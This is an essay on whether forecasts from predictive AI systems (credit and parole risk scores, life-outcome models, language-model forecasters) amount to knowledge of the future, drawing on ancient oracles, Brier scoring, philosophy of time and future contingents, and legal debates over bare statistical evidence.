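# Predictive AI as an Oracle: Whether Model Forecasts Count as Knowledge of the Future

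## What it means to treat a predictive model as an oracle

In the ancient Greek world, an oracle was a shrine where people believed a god answered their questions, or the priest or priestess who delivered the answers. Predictive artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses past data to estimate something nobody has yet observed, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a government will fall. Both critics and enthusiasts now compare the two. The comparison raises an old problem in the theory of knowledge. If a model gives a 30% chance that a particular person will default on a loan, does anybody then know something about that person's future?

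Here, an oracle is any source whose statements about the future people accept on its authority. Machine-learning researchers use the word for a hypothetical predictor that is never wrong. The two senses shouldn't be confused, since a system can gain great authority while often being wrong. A forecast, or prediction, is a stated estimate of a future outcome, usually a probability.

### From lead tablets to fitted models

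The best evidence for what people asked an oracle comes from Dodona, in north-western Greece, where visitors to the sanctuary of Zeus and Dione wrote their questions on thin strips of lead. Thousands of the strips survive, and about 1,500 are informative. *Consultation and Cognition* (Bowden and Eidinow, 2026) reports that fewer than two percent of the questions concern politics and that about one visitor in five asked whether to marry. Most questions are about either whether it is better to do something or which gods to sacrifice to in order to get something. Most could be answered with a yes or no.

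The historian Esther Eidinow (2020), in *Learning to Live with Uncertainty*, points out that the typical visitor had already narrowed their choice to two courses of action within their own power, and asked only which would be better. Some visitors asked about the future, including one group who wanted to know whether plague or famine threatened them, and others asked about the past, such as suspected crimes or hidden treasure. Eidinow sees consultation as a way of living with uncertainty, and doubts that it was a surrender of judgement. If she is right, the oracle in practice gave advice far more often than it made predictions, and the modern picture of it owes more to later literary stories than to the tablets.

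A predictive model produces an estimate, and somebody else has to turn it into advice. Its developers collect records of past cases with known outcomes, choose a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and adjust those numbers until the function's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The function can then produce a probability for a new case. In Véliz and Green's *Prophecy* (2026), an Oxford podcast, the philosopher Carissa Véliz describes this as filling in blanks. She adds that all data is historical, so the method assumes that the future looks like the past. An institution turns the estimate into advice when it picks a cut-off. A bank that chooses to refuse every applicant with an estimated risk above 20% has turned a probability into a yes or no, like the answers given at Dodona.

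The debate involves three kinds of system. One is the risk score, a forecast about one person, expressed as a number or category, that feeds a decision about that person. Lenders, insurers, employers and courts all use risk scores, which are older than machine learning. The parole scales that the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised in the 1920s included an item on the national origin of a man's father. According to *Compounding Injustice* (2020), COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, still has a section on "Family Criminality", with questions about relatives' arrests and convictions.

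Models of life outcomes are more ambitious. They use a broad record of a person's circumstances to estimate outcomes such as school grades, income, illness and early death. Because the estimates need not inform any particular decision, these models are the clearest test of whether a life is predictable.

Language-model forecasters estimate the chances of public events. A company takes a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude and adds a program that guides it through a long search for evidence before it gives a probability. Developers compare these systems with superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events.

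### Scoring a forecaster

All three kinds of system give probabilities, which are hard to check. If a model gives a borrower a 20% chance of default and the borrower defaults, that one case doesn't show whether the model was wrong. Two measures help when there are many cases to check.

The first is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, events given 80% about 80% of the time, and so on. The other is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the probability, square the gap, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose a lender's model scores ten applicants:

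| Applicant | Forecast chance of default | Defaulted? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| B | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| C | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| D | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
| E | 0.2 | yes | 0.64 |
| F | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| G | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| H | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| I | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| J | 0.8 | no | 0.64 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.60, so the Brier score is 0.16. The model is also perfectly calibrated on these ten, since one in five of the low-risk group defaulted and four in five of the high-risk group did. An oracle in the machine-learning sense would score 0. Rounding every forecast to certainty, 0 for A to E and 1 for F to J, would raise the score to 0.20, because the two wrong forecasts would add more to it than the eight right ones would take off.

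A forecaster who gives every applicant a 50% chance of default is also perfectly calibrated, since half of the ten defaulted, but these forecasts don't help the lender tell who will default. Calibration doesn't measure that ability. The Brier score does reflect it, and is worse for this forecaster, at 0.25 against 0.16 for the earlier forecasts. A calibrated forecaster's Brier score equals the variance of the outcomes (here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) minus the variance of the forecasts, which is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, for the earlier forecasts and zero when every forecast is 50%.

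Even the better model could not distinguish E from A, B, C and D. It only placed E in a group of which about a fifth would default. A low Brier score alone doesn't prove much either. If only 3% of borrowers default, a forecaster who gives everyone a 3% chance of defaulting scores about 0.03, which looks excellent even though the forecasts contain no information about any individual. Brier scores are useful only for comparing forecasters on the same cases.

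### Véliz's case against prediction

Véliz, who teaches at Oxford, makes the fullest recent case against machine prophecy in her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026. Its opening calls predictions "speculative, wishful, powerful, limited and harmful", as quoted in Martin Cohen's review, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026). Each of these five charges needs its own evidence.

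Véliz (2026) argues in *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That’s bad news* that predictions are speculative, "at best, educated guesses", because facts concern what has happened, so there are no facts yet about the future. Predictions are also wishful, because the people who make them often want them to come true. Muhammad Ali, for example, tried to frighten Joe Frazier before their 1971 fight by predicting that it would be "no contest", and he lost. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz compares Ali with technology executives who announce that everyone will soon use AI for everything, which she classes as marketing.

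The book's central charge concerns power. She argues that a prediction looks like a description but works more like a command. She tells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France had decided to kill. The king first asked him how long he had to live. The astrologer relied on his shrewd understanding of the king rather than on the stars, and replied that he would die three days before His Majesty. Louis spared him.

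By "limited" Véliz means that some things can't be predicted. Test audiences disliked *Seinfeld*, and she argues that no algorithm working from past sitcoms would have picked it. She also endorses Karl Popper's argument, which she explained to Warburton in *The best books on Prophecy*, that the course of history depends on future discoveries, and that anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. As for harm, a model that predicts someone will struggle financially can lead lenders to deny them credit, which makes their finances worse. A model's mistakes also stay hidden, because nobody finds out whether an applicant rejected by an algorithm would have been an excellent employee.

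Of these charges, wishfulness fits a chief executive's announcement much better than a credit model, whose developers can test it on cases they held back. Using forecasts to exercise power does not generally imply ignorance, though Véliz sometimes moves quickly from one to the other. A card cheat who has marked the deck has power over the other players because he knows what they hold. Showing that forecasts are instruments of power therefore leaves open whether they are also knowledge.

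Véliz accepts some kinds of prediction, such as the weather forecasts she checks every day. In McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), an interview for the Lawfare podcast, she praises the use of AI to predict how molecules will interact, because the model narrows down the candidates and laboratory scientists then test them. She treats predictions about people differently. "Predictions about things don't affect things", whereas a prediction about a person changes what others expect of that person and how they treat them. She also accepts forecasts about populations, for public health or supply chains. She opposes using predictions about individuals to decide on jobs, grants or sentences, which she considers the same as passing a verdict.

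Véliz's distinction between forecasting things and forecasting people works as a rule of thumb for where feedback is likely, but feedback depends on whether anybody acts on the forecast in a way that affects the outcome. If an engineer forecasts that a bridge will fail and the city repairs it, the forecast has affected the bridge. Véliz allows forecasts about populations, yet in her own example a financial agency's warning about a country makes investors flee. A forecast about a person that stays in a sealed envelope changes nothing. Véliz also has a moral objection that does not depend on feedback and would stand even if the forecasts were excellent. She writes that to forecast people as one forecasts weather is to treat them as "inert objects" and not as agents who can defy their odds.

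### How systems come to look like foretelling

Some of the oracle's authority comes from presentation, including names. Véliz notes that one of the largest technology companies is called Oracle, but it made its fortune in databases, so its name is weak evidence of how people treat forecasts. The newer forecasting companies are better examples. One is called Preseen, and another, manticAI, takes its name from *mantis*, the Greek word for a seer.

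AI forecasting systems are marketed on their results. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he met a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Another told him of beating the stock market by 25%.

Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system returned 7% after five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is impressive and shows that the three reason alike, but nobody can tell whether they are right until the question resolves in 2040. When he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, one system gave 1% and the other 2.2%. A user who saw only one of those figures would not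 know that the other differed by more than a factor of two.

FutureSearch supported its 7% with a written argument and 212 sources, far more than a pilgrim received at Dodona, and a user who reads the argument is not treating the system as an oracle. Scientists sometimes use the word for systems that predict accurately without explaining why. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (2024) applies it to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the folded shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy but supplies no theory of why they fold that way. Biologists can still check the shapes in a laboratory, but a rejected job applicant has neither an explanation nor a way to check the prediction.

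Users may not defer to a model as much as its presentation invites. In the video work *AI Fortune-Teller* (2026), participants received guidance that appeared to come from an AI and then learned that it came from a *mudang*, a Korean shaman. All of them kept their original attitude to the guidance, saying that advice was only advice and the choice was theirs. The deception was staged for a film, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reminder that people can consult a source without obeying it.

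### The case for forecasting

Defenders of predictive AI can grant that a forecast is a guess without counting that against it, because some guesses are far better than others and we can test which. An ancient seer could word a prophecy so that it fitted whatever happened, but a forecaster who repeatedly gives probabilities, such as 20%, for precisely worded questions can be scored against the outcomes. On this view, testability separates a model from an oracle, because users don't have to take its forecasts on trust.

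AI forecasts are also getting better. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters were nearly as good as the best humans in open competition and much cheaper to consult. According to Astral Codex Ten, an answer from human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so few institutions ask for one.

I think the strongest consideration for any working official is that institutions have to make predictions. A judge deciding on bail, for example, has to form some view of whether the defendant will come back for trial.

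The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, as summarised in *Compounding Injustice*, compare such decisions to choosing whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on a good estimate of rain and not on a theory of what causes it. If the alternative to a model is an official's hunch, that hunch is also a forecast, and usually nobody checks its accuracy. In *Imperfect Oracle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) argues that human judgement is systematically flawed and that AI is better in important respects. But according to Harvard Law School, he also warns against asking AI to foresee a revolution, a hit song or whether two people will fall in love, which puts him close to Véliz on the limits of prediction.

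Véliz proposes that institutions prefer clear criteria, which a person can see and contest, to statistical pattern-matching. This is a serious proposal, but it does not eliminate prediction. A lender's rule that repayments may not exceed a third of income exists because income correlates with repayment, so the rule is a crude risk score with one input. But an applicant can read the rule, dispute the figures, or earn more and reapply. The choice is therefore often between a more accurate forecast and one that is easier to contest, so it matters how much more accurate the first one is.

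When McBrien and colleagues pressed Véliz on why people should not both predict and prepare, she said she encourages people to do both. The disagreement is narrower than the titles of the books suggest, and the evidence has to settle three questions. Are there any facts about the future to know? If so, do forecasts from a model that scores well count as knowledge of those facts, including facts about a particular person and not just about people like them? And when a forecast comes true, did it describe the outcome or help cause it?

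## Conceptual argument: whether there are facts about the future to know

A forecast can be knowledge of the future only if there is something about the future to know, and Véliz denies that there is. Martin Cohen quotes her argument in his review for The Philosopher. In steps, it runs:

1. Facts belong to the present and the past.
2. The future has not happened, and what has not happened does not exist.
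3. There are no facts about what does not exist.
4. So there are no facts about the future.
5. So no prediction is knowledge.

Steps 1 and 4 make the same claim, so the support has to come from steps 2 and 3. Step 5 is the conclusion she draws in Véliz and Green, where she objects that the machine-learning ideal of a perfect predictor assumes the future is knowable "and it is not". It also needs the premise that people can know only what is true, which nearly every philosopher accepts. Someone who is certain that Paris is in Spain doesn't know it, because it is false. So if no claim about next year is true yet, nobody can know anything about next year.

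Step 3 has an immediate problem, because the past no longer exists either. Julius Caesar does not exist now, yet it is a fact that he crossed the Rubicon. Véliz wants facts about the past, so she needs a theory of time that includes the past in reality but not the future. The growing block theory, which the philosopher C. D. Broad defended in 1923, does this. It describes reality as a block that grows as time passes, with the present as its newest layer. Presentism, the view that only present things exist, would suit her less well. On this view, neither Caesar nor next year's defaulters exist, so a presentist who denies facts about the future has to explain why there are still facts about Caesar.

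Eternalists reject both theories. They hold that past, present and future things all exist, and that "now" works like "here". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* compares times to Turin, Milan and Venice, which lie in a line from west to east. Someone in Milan has no reason to think Venice less real than Turin. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued for such a view from special relativity, according to which observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now. If eternalists are right, step 2 is false, because next year's defaults exist and lenders are just badly placed to find out about them.

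So the argument assumes one side of an unresolved dispute about time. In the passage Cohen quotes, Véliz supports that side by saying that the future is "not yet here". Eternalists agree that it isn't here but hold that it exists anyway, just as Venice exists when someone is in Milan.

### The sea battle

Aristotle gave the problem its classic form in chapter 9 of *On Interpretation*, where he discusses the statement that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Philosophers call such statements future contingents because they concern events that may or may not happen.

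Aristotle reasons that if the statement "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is already true, nothing the admirals decide tonight can prevent the battle, and if it is already false, nothing they decide can bring it about. So if every statement is either true or false, as the principle of bivalence holds, whatever happens has to happen. Aristotle found this absurd, because people deliberate and their deliberations make a difference. On the usual reading, he concluded that the statement is not yet either true or false.

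Aristotle thought that nothing yet exists to make "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" true or false, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows whether the battle will happen. "There was a sea battle yesterday" is true or false even if no messenger has arrived with the news. Véliz makes a claim similar to Aristotle's about all predictions.

If statements about an undecided future are neither true nor false, it is hard to explain why "either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not" sounds true whatever happens. Aristotle accepted the sentence as true. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz built a logic with a third value, indeterminate, in which an "either/or" statement is indeterminate if both halves are, so the sentence is not true in his logic. Supervaluationists call a statement true when it is true in every possible continuation of the present. Every continuation either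 contains a battle or doesn't, so the whole sentence is true although neither half is.

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham attacked an earlier step, from "it is true" to "it has to happen". In the encyclopedia's example, Rob tells Bob in the middle of a horse race that "Frisco will win", and Bob, who has bet on Frisco, replies that he hopes that's true. Bob is not hoping that Frisco's victory is inevitable. If Frisco wins, Bob will say that Rob was right, but will still think that the horse could have lost. For Ockhamists, one of the possible futures is the one that will actually happen, and a prediction is true today if it comes true in that future. Their opponents ask what could distinguish that future today if the others are still possible.

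The philosopher Patrick Todd gives a more radical answer in *The Open Future* (2021), arguing that future contingents are all false. As Mitchell Green sets it out in a review, *The Open Future* (2023), Todd's metaphysical argument has two premises. The first is that all truth depends on how things are at present, and the second is that the truth of a future contingent would not depend on this. Bigg and Miller fill in the reasoning in *On the idea that all future tensed contingents are false*. If future things do not exist, only the present and the laws of nature could make a statement about the future true, and they do not necessitate an undetermined event.

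Todd also proposes that "there will be a battle" is true only if a battle happens in every future that is still available. If a battle happens in some available futures but not in others, "there will be a battle" and "there will be no battle" are both false. Todd makes this less strange by comparing "will" with "must". Suppose Jack has to give to one of three equally good charities. For each charity, it is false that he must give to that one, and nobody finds this paradoxical.

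| View | "There will be a battle" | "There will be no battle" | "Either there will be or there won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Supervaluationists | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | true |
| Todd | false | false | false |
| Ockhamists | true if a battle follows | true if none follows | true |

On three of the four views, there is nothing true to know about an undetermined event, which appears to favour Véliz. But Todd assumes that the past and the laws of nature leave more than one future open and that future things do not exist, and Véliz would have to defend both assumptions. Todd also limits his thesis to events that present causes leave undetermined, while step 4 covers everything that has not happened yet.

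The view is also hard to accept. MacFarlane, who like Todd rejects a single actual future, lists eight problems for it in his reply, *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*. In one, a battle is raging and somebody predicted it yesterday. We would say the prediction was true, but Todd has to say it was false. In another, a forecaster who gives a battle a 50% chance would, on Todd's view, be giving 50% to a statement she ought to think false.

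Todd replies that the chance of an event differs from the chance that a statement predicting it is true. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but the statement "the coin will land heads" has zero chance of being true. A sensible bettor cares about the chance of heads, which measures what Todd calls the strength of the world's current tendencies. MacFarlane answers that probabilities often measure a person's uncertainty instead. Someone who believes that the laws of physics have already settled how the coin will land can still sensibly give heads a probability of 50%, because they don't know the outcome.

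Todd's reply matters for predictive AI even if MacFarlane is right that it doesn't cover every case. According to Green, Todd thinks we could replace much of our talk about the future with talk about present tendencies, plans or schedules. "It will rain tomorrow" becomes a remark about today's weather systems. A lender's forecast would then be a claim about how strongly an applicant's present circumstances tend towards default, and Véliz agrees that there are facts about the present. So someone could deny that there are any facts about the future and still think that a good forecast conveys knowledge. What that knowledge is about, and whether it concerns the applicant or only people like them, is a separate question.

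### Eclipses and elections

Cohen's own objection is simpler. He points out that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow, and that the sun will rise in the east unless something drastic happens to the solar system. Both look like facts. The sunrise is the better example, since truths of arithmetic have no date. Tomorrow's sunrise hasn't happened, so by step 2 it does not exist, and by step 3 there is no fact about it.

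Véliz accepts that her argument also covers scientific predictions, which is consistent. She told Warburton that "even quite scientific predictions are not facts". But astronomers have calculated that a total eclipse of the sun will cross southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027. If her argument is sound, they don't know that it will, for the same reason that pollsters don't know who will win the next election. No step in the argument is about people or machines, so it applies to an almanac as much as to a credit model and can't explain what is wrong with the credit model in particular. And since Véliz relies on weather forecasts, she can't hold that a forecast should be ignored just because it isn't a fact.

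She wants to distinguish people from planets. A narrower version of the argument, restricted like Todd's to undetermined events, could do this only if planetary motions are determined and human choices are not. Philosophers have long disputed whether human choices are undetermined, and the standard example of an undetermined event in physics, the decay of a radioactive atom, involves nobody's choice.

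The restriction also rules out much everyday knowledge. *Knowledge of future contingents* (Iacona, 2021) describes Mr Brown, a methodical old man who goes for a walk every morning at ten. At ten to ten his neighbour, who has often watched him leave, says that he will go out in about ten minutes. Most people would say that she knows this, yet an unexpected visitor might keep him in. Similarly, someone who sets an alarm for six and says "tomorrow I'll wake up early" seems to know that, though a tsetse fly might bite him in the night and make him sleep until noon.

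Iacona contrasts these with predictions nobody would claim to know, such as that a coin will land heads or that a team will win a final 3–1. If we know nothing about events that might turn out otherwise, the neighbour is as ignorant about Mr Brown's walk as a gambler is about the coin. Iacona is unconvinced by the reply that the neighbour knows only that a walk is probable. She can say "I knew it!" if Mr Brown appears on time but not if a visitor keeps him in, even though in both cases she knew at ten to ten that a walk was probable, so the word "knew" must refer to the walk itself.

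Trenton Merricks pointed out an odd consequence of this in *A Dilemma for any Theory of Knowledge* (1995). The neighbour's evidence at ten to ten is the same whether or not a visitor turns up a few minutes later. So either her knowing something now depends on what has not happened yet, or nobody knows much about the future. Merricks thinks every theory of knowledge must imply one or the other. The first option is less strange than it sounds, because whether a shot is the winning shot also depends on what happens afterwards.

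Cariani's *Human Foreknowledge* argues that someone who believes the future is open can still reject scepticism about knowing it, though Cariani doesn't commit himself to an open future. His example is a crystal glass dropped from the tenth floor, which he says he knows will shatter. The argument against him is that knowledge requires truth, that whatever is true is settled, and that the shattering isn't settled if the future is objectively open. Cariani rejects the second premise, noting that a person who believes in an open future already denies that if a coin lands heads, it was settled that it would. He proposes that until the glass hits the ground, it may be unsettled whether he knew it would shatter. He compares this with standing on the border between Washington and Maryland, where a person is definitely in one or the other but not definitely in either.

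A weaker claim than Véliz's withstands these arguments. Any knowledge we have of the future is inductive and fallible, and it is harder to get where people can respond to the forecast.

Knowledge of the future is inductive because future events leave no traces in the present. A footprint is evidence of yesterday's walk because the walk caused it, but tomorrow's walk has not caused anything yet. We have to reason from past cases or from causes already at work. Cariani cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's suggestion that reasoning from present causes can give knowledge when the same cause produces both the belief and the event. A person knows that the ice cream will melt, for example, if the heat of the room causes both her belief and the melting. Astronomers are in this position with eclipses, because the present orbits explain both the published date and the eclipse. A lender is in a much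 worse position, because an applicant's postcode and payment history may correlate with default without causing it.

Knowledge of the future is fallible, but so is most knowledge of the past. The encyclopedia contrasts the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow with the prediction that 3,245 pigeons will walk in Piazza San Marco. It likewise contrasts the statement that dinosaurs disappeared long ago with the statement that a mosquito annoyed Caesar while he was crossing the Rubicon. We are well placed to assert the first of each pair but not the second. The quality of the evidence matters more here than whether the event is past or future. Iacona has since defended a similar conclusion in *On Ninan's Puzzle of Easy Foreknowledge* (2026), arguing that we need not treat knowledge of the future as significantly different from knowledge of the past.

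Véliz has a point about how people respond to predictions. People are not unpredictable as such, since Mr Brown's walks are about as regular as the tides. But if his neighbour leans out of the window and tells him he is about to leave the house, he might be amused and go anyway, or irritated and stay in. Her knowledge is therefore reliable only until she tells him.

### Knowing by deciding

Mr Brown also knows that he will go out at ten, but he knows it because he has decided to go, whereas his neighbour knows it from keeping a record of Mr Brown's mornings.

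Elizabeth Anscombe emphasized the difference between predictions and expressions of intention in *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction based on how the speaker feels. "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention, and if someone asks why, the answer is a reason for walking, not evidence that the walk will occur. In Anscombe's example, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. At the end the two lists may be identical. But if both lists say butter and the basket contains margarine, the man's mistake is in what he did, and he should go back and change it, while the detective's mistake is in his list.

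A predictive model is in the detective's position. If it gives a borrower a 90% chance of default and she repays, she has not made an error. Her own plan to repay is like the shopping list. If she misses a payment, she has failed to carry out the plan, not made a bad estimate.

In a 1958 article, Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued that a person can be certain of what he will do because he has reasons for doing it, not because he has observed himself. If he claims to be certain because of his past behaviour, he implies that the action is not really voluntary. While he is still making up his mind, he can't treat the question as already settled by evidence.

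In a 1971 lecture, Paul Grice imagined a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by Tuesday evening. Grice thought the man's friend would be right to be baffled, because intending to do something seems to involve believing that one will do it. But if that belief rests on the intention and not on evidence, it looks like a permitted form of wishful thinking. Grice answered that the person is entitled to the belief because their own will is going to bring the action about, whereas someone who hopes for sunshine has no such influence on the weather.

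Berislav Marušić applies the idea to difficult undertakings in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). A couple may vow to stay together for life while knowing that many marriages end in divorce. Marušić argues that if staying together is up to them, they should settle whether they will do it by asking whether they have good reason to, and the divorce rate isn't an answer to that question. A couple who adopted the rate as their forecast would be treating their marriage as if it were someone else's.

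The obvious objection is that a sincere decision can be a poor guide to what someone will do. A smoker who has already sworn to give up nine times may be sincere the tenth time, but his friends would be foolish to bet on him, and he would be a little foolish to feel sure. I think the objection is partly right. His track record bears on whether, and how far, quitting is up to him, so he can't ignore it. Iacona's example of an early riser shows how decision and evidence combine. The early riser believes he'll be up because he has decided to catch a train at eight, and he has set an alarm because he knows that deciding isn't enough to wake him.

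A lender and a borrower can look at the same record and reasonably expect different things, because the lender has to rely on evidence, including the borrower's promise, while the borrower has to decide whether to pay. This difference doesn't make the lender's estimate wrong. It also doesn't justify a borrower's confidence about things outside her control, such as whether her employer will still be in business.

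The borrower makes a mistake, though, if she takes the lender's estimate as settling what she will do. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Rennick 2021) gives a comic example of the same mistake. Joakim is deciding what to wear when he remembers that the Delphic Oracle texted him that morning to say what he will wear. He puts on the black kimono, pleased to have saved himself the effort of choosing, but he has no reason for wearing it except that the oracle said he would. This hardly matters with a kimono, but a borrower who reasons like Joakim stops asking whether to cut her spending this month and, like the detective, waits to see whether she does.

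She has also misread the forecast. The model's developers fitted it to the records of people, most of whom were trying to decide what to do. Its estimates reflect how such people tended to fare, so they aren't evidence that deciding makes no difference. She would do better to treat the forecast as information about obstacles. If most defaults among people with her record follow the loss of a second job, she can plan for that loss.

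### The Idle Argument

The thought that there is no point in trying, because the outcome is already fixed, has an ancient name. Philosophers called it the Idle Argument, and Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, in the first century BC:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
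3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The idle argument, that effort is pointless if the outcome is fated, is no stronger or weaker with truth in place of fate. If it is already true that a borrower will default, the argument goes, she has no reason to economise. Eternalists and Ockhamists both hold that there are already truths about such future events, so they need an answer to it.

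Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, had a reply to this argument. The Stoics believed that everything happens by fate, so he couldn't reject the third premise. He objected instead to the phrase "whether or not". A patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, in which case the call is as much a part of fate as the recovery. Chrysippus called such outcomes co-fated with the actions that lead to them. Similarly, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it doesn't follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent.

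His other example was Laius, king of Thebes and father of Oedipus. One can't say that Laius will have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman. The example was pointed because Laius had received an oracle. In Euripides's version, Apollo tells him not to father a child, because any child he has will kill him. Laius gets drunk, fathers one, and has the baby left on a mountain to die. Oedipus survives, grows up in Corinth without knowing who his parents are, and kills Laius in a quarrel on the road.

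The Oedipus story, the usual illustration of inescapable fate, does not support the Idle Argument, because Laius dies as a result of what he did about the prophecy. If he had raised Oedipus at home, Oedipus would have recognized him when they met. Rennick counts the story as a self-fulfilling prophecy, one that comes true partly because someone knows of it, and she points out that even in cases of real foreknowledge the outcome need not be fated. In an example she borrows, an archaeologist travels back thousands of years to find out whose skeleton he has dug up, dies there, and becomes the skeleton. Given that he found his own bones, he was going to make the journey, but he didn't have to. If he had not been going to make it, the skeleton would have been someone else's.

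Véliz draws a practical lesson from the myth. She told Warburton that if Oedipus had laughed at the oracle that he would kill his father and marry his mother, he would never have left Corinth and probably would not have fulfilled it. That seems right about Oedipus, but laughing at the oracle is poor advice for Laius as Euripides tells the story. Laius's warning was conditional, and heeding it by not having a child would have saved him.

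Carneades, who led Plato's Academy about fifty years after Chrysippus's death, thought the oracle could not have known that Oedipus would kill his father. Cicero reports his view that even Apollo could foretell only those events that causes already in nature made necessary, and that no such causes made this killing necessary. Véliz wants to draw very nearly the same line between planets and people. Both views depend on the assumption that nothing already in place determines what a person will do.

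In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, by contrast, Jocasta recalls an oracle that Laius would be killed by their child, with no condition he could act on. A borrower who receives only a risk score of 80% is in much the same position. She learns how people with records like hers have fared, but not which of their actions made the difference.

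## Conceptual argument: whether a probability is knowledge about a person

Suppose a probation service's model gives each of 1,000 people leaving prison a 30% risk of reoffending within two years. Two years later, 300 have reoffended, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. One of the 1,000 was Neil, a 22-year-old with a warehouse job. What did the official who gave him his score know about him that day?

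If her records were good, she knew that about three in ten people with Neil's score had gone on to reoffend. That frequency is a fact about other people, so it is a further claim that Neil himself had a 30% chance of reoffending. She may have known that probability too, but she certainly didn't know what Neil would do. Her best guess for each person would have been that they wouldn't reoffend, and she would have been wrong 300 times.

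Defenders who call a risk score knowledge tend to mean knowledge of the frequency, while critics who deny it tend to mean knowledge of what Neil will do. Both can be right, but the harder question is whether anyone can know that Neil's own probability is 30%.

### Lottery tickets

Philosophers use lotteries to show that the official might not be able to foresee Neil's conduct even if his score were 1% or 99% instead of 30%. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that Bert has bought five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred knows this and nothing else that bears on the draw, so he rightly thinks it 95% probable that Bert will lose. He concludes that Bert will lose, and Bert does, but Alfred didn't know that he would. If the organisers sold a million tickets and Bert still held five, Alfred would be surer but still wouldn't know.

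The example doesn't depend on the future being open. For readers who doubt that "Bert will lose" is true before the draw, Thomson offers a game in which Bert has already drawn five cards from a deck of cards numbered 1 to 100 and put them back without looking. Alfred believes that none of them was number 73. There is already a fact about whether he is right, but he still doesn't know. So even if Véliz is wrong to say that there are no facts about the future, a very high score might still fall short of knowledge.

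*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains what Alfred is missing by comparing two cases with the same odds. In the first, you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. You don't know that you have lost. In the second, your ticket had better odds, perhaps one in a thousand, but you have read the winning numbers in the newspaper and yours weren't there. Newspapers misprint things, so suppose the chance that you won is also one in a million. In this case, nearly everyone would say that you know you lost.

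Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Your belief that you lost the lottery is sensitive if you checked the numbers in the newspaper, because if you had won, the paper would almost certainly have printed your numbers and you would not believe that you had lost. The belief is not sensitive if you based it only on the odds, which would have been the same even if you had won.

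Neil's score is like the bare odds. If he had been going to stay out of trouble, his age, record and job on the day of release would have been much the same, and so would his score.

### Bare statistics in court

This problem arose in law before it arose in machine learning. In one of Thomson's cases, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night and she breaks both legs. She couldn't see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab ran six of every ten taxis in town that night. A civil claimant has to show only that her case is more probable than not, yet most people are still uneasy about making Red Cab pay. In another of Thomson's cases, Tice and Simonson independently fire shotguns at the same man. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills him. It is 95% probable that the pellet was Tice's, but convicting Tice of murder on that basis seems wrong.

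Enoch and colleagues compare two kinds of evidence that a bus belongs to the Blue Bus Company. One is an eyewitness who identifies it as the company's and is right about 70% of the time. The other is the bare fact that the company runs 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness but not the market share, so the probability can't be what troubles people. Psychologists have found the same reluctance in experimental subjects and, as Ross notes, call it the Wells effect.

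Thomson argues that people want evidence with a causal link to the fact in question. A witness's belief that the cab looked red counts because the cab's being red would explain it. If a red cab with a clearly drunk driver crashed four blocks further on, that would count too, because his drunkenness would explain both accidents. Red Cab's market share explains nothing about this accident. Thomson accepts statistics when they have such a link. When a rejected job applicant shows that a firm's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, the figures are evidence that the firm intends to discriminate, which would also explain why it rejected him.

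By this test, a risk score combines both kinds of evidence. If Neil has an untreated drug addiction, it may explain both his past thefts and a future one, so his record of theft is like the second crash. His father's arrests are more like the market share.

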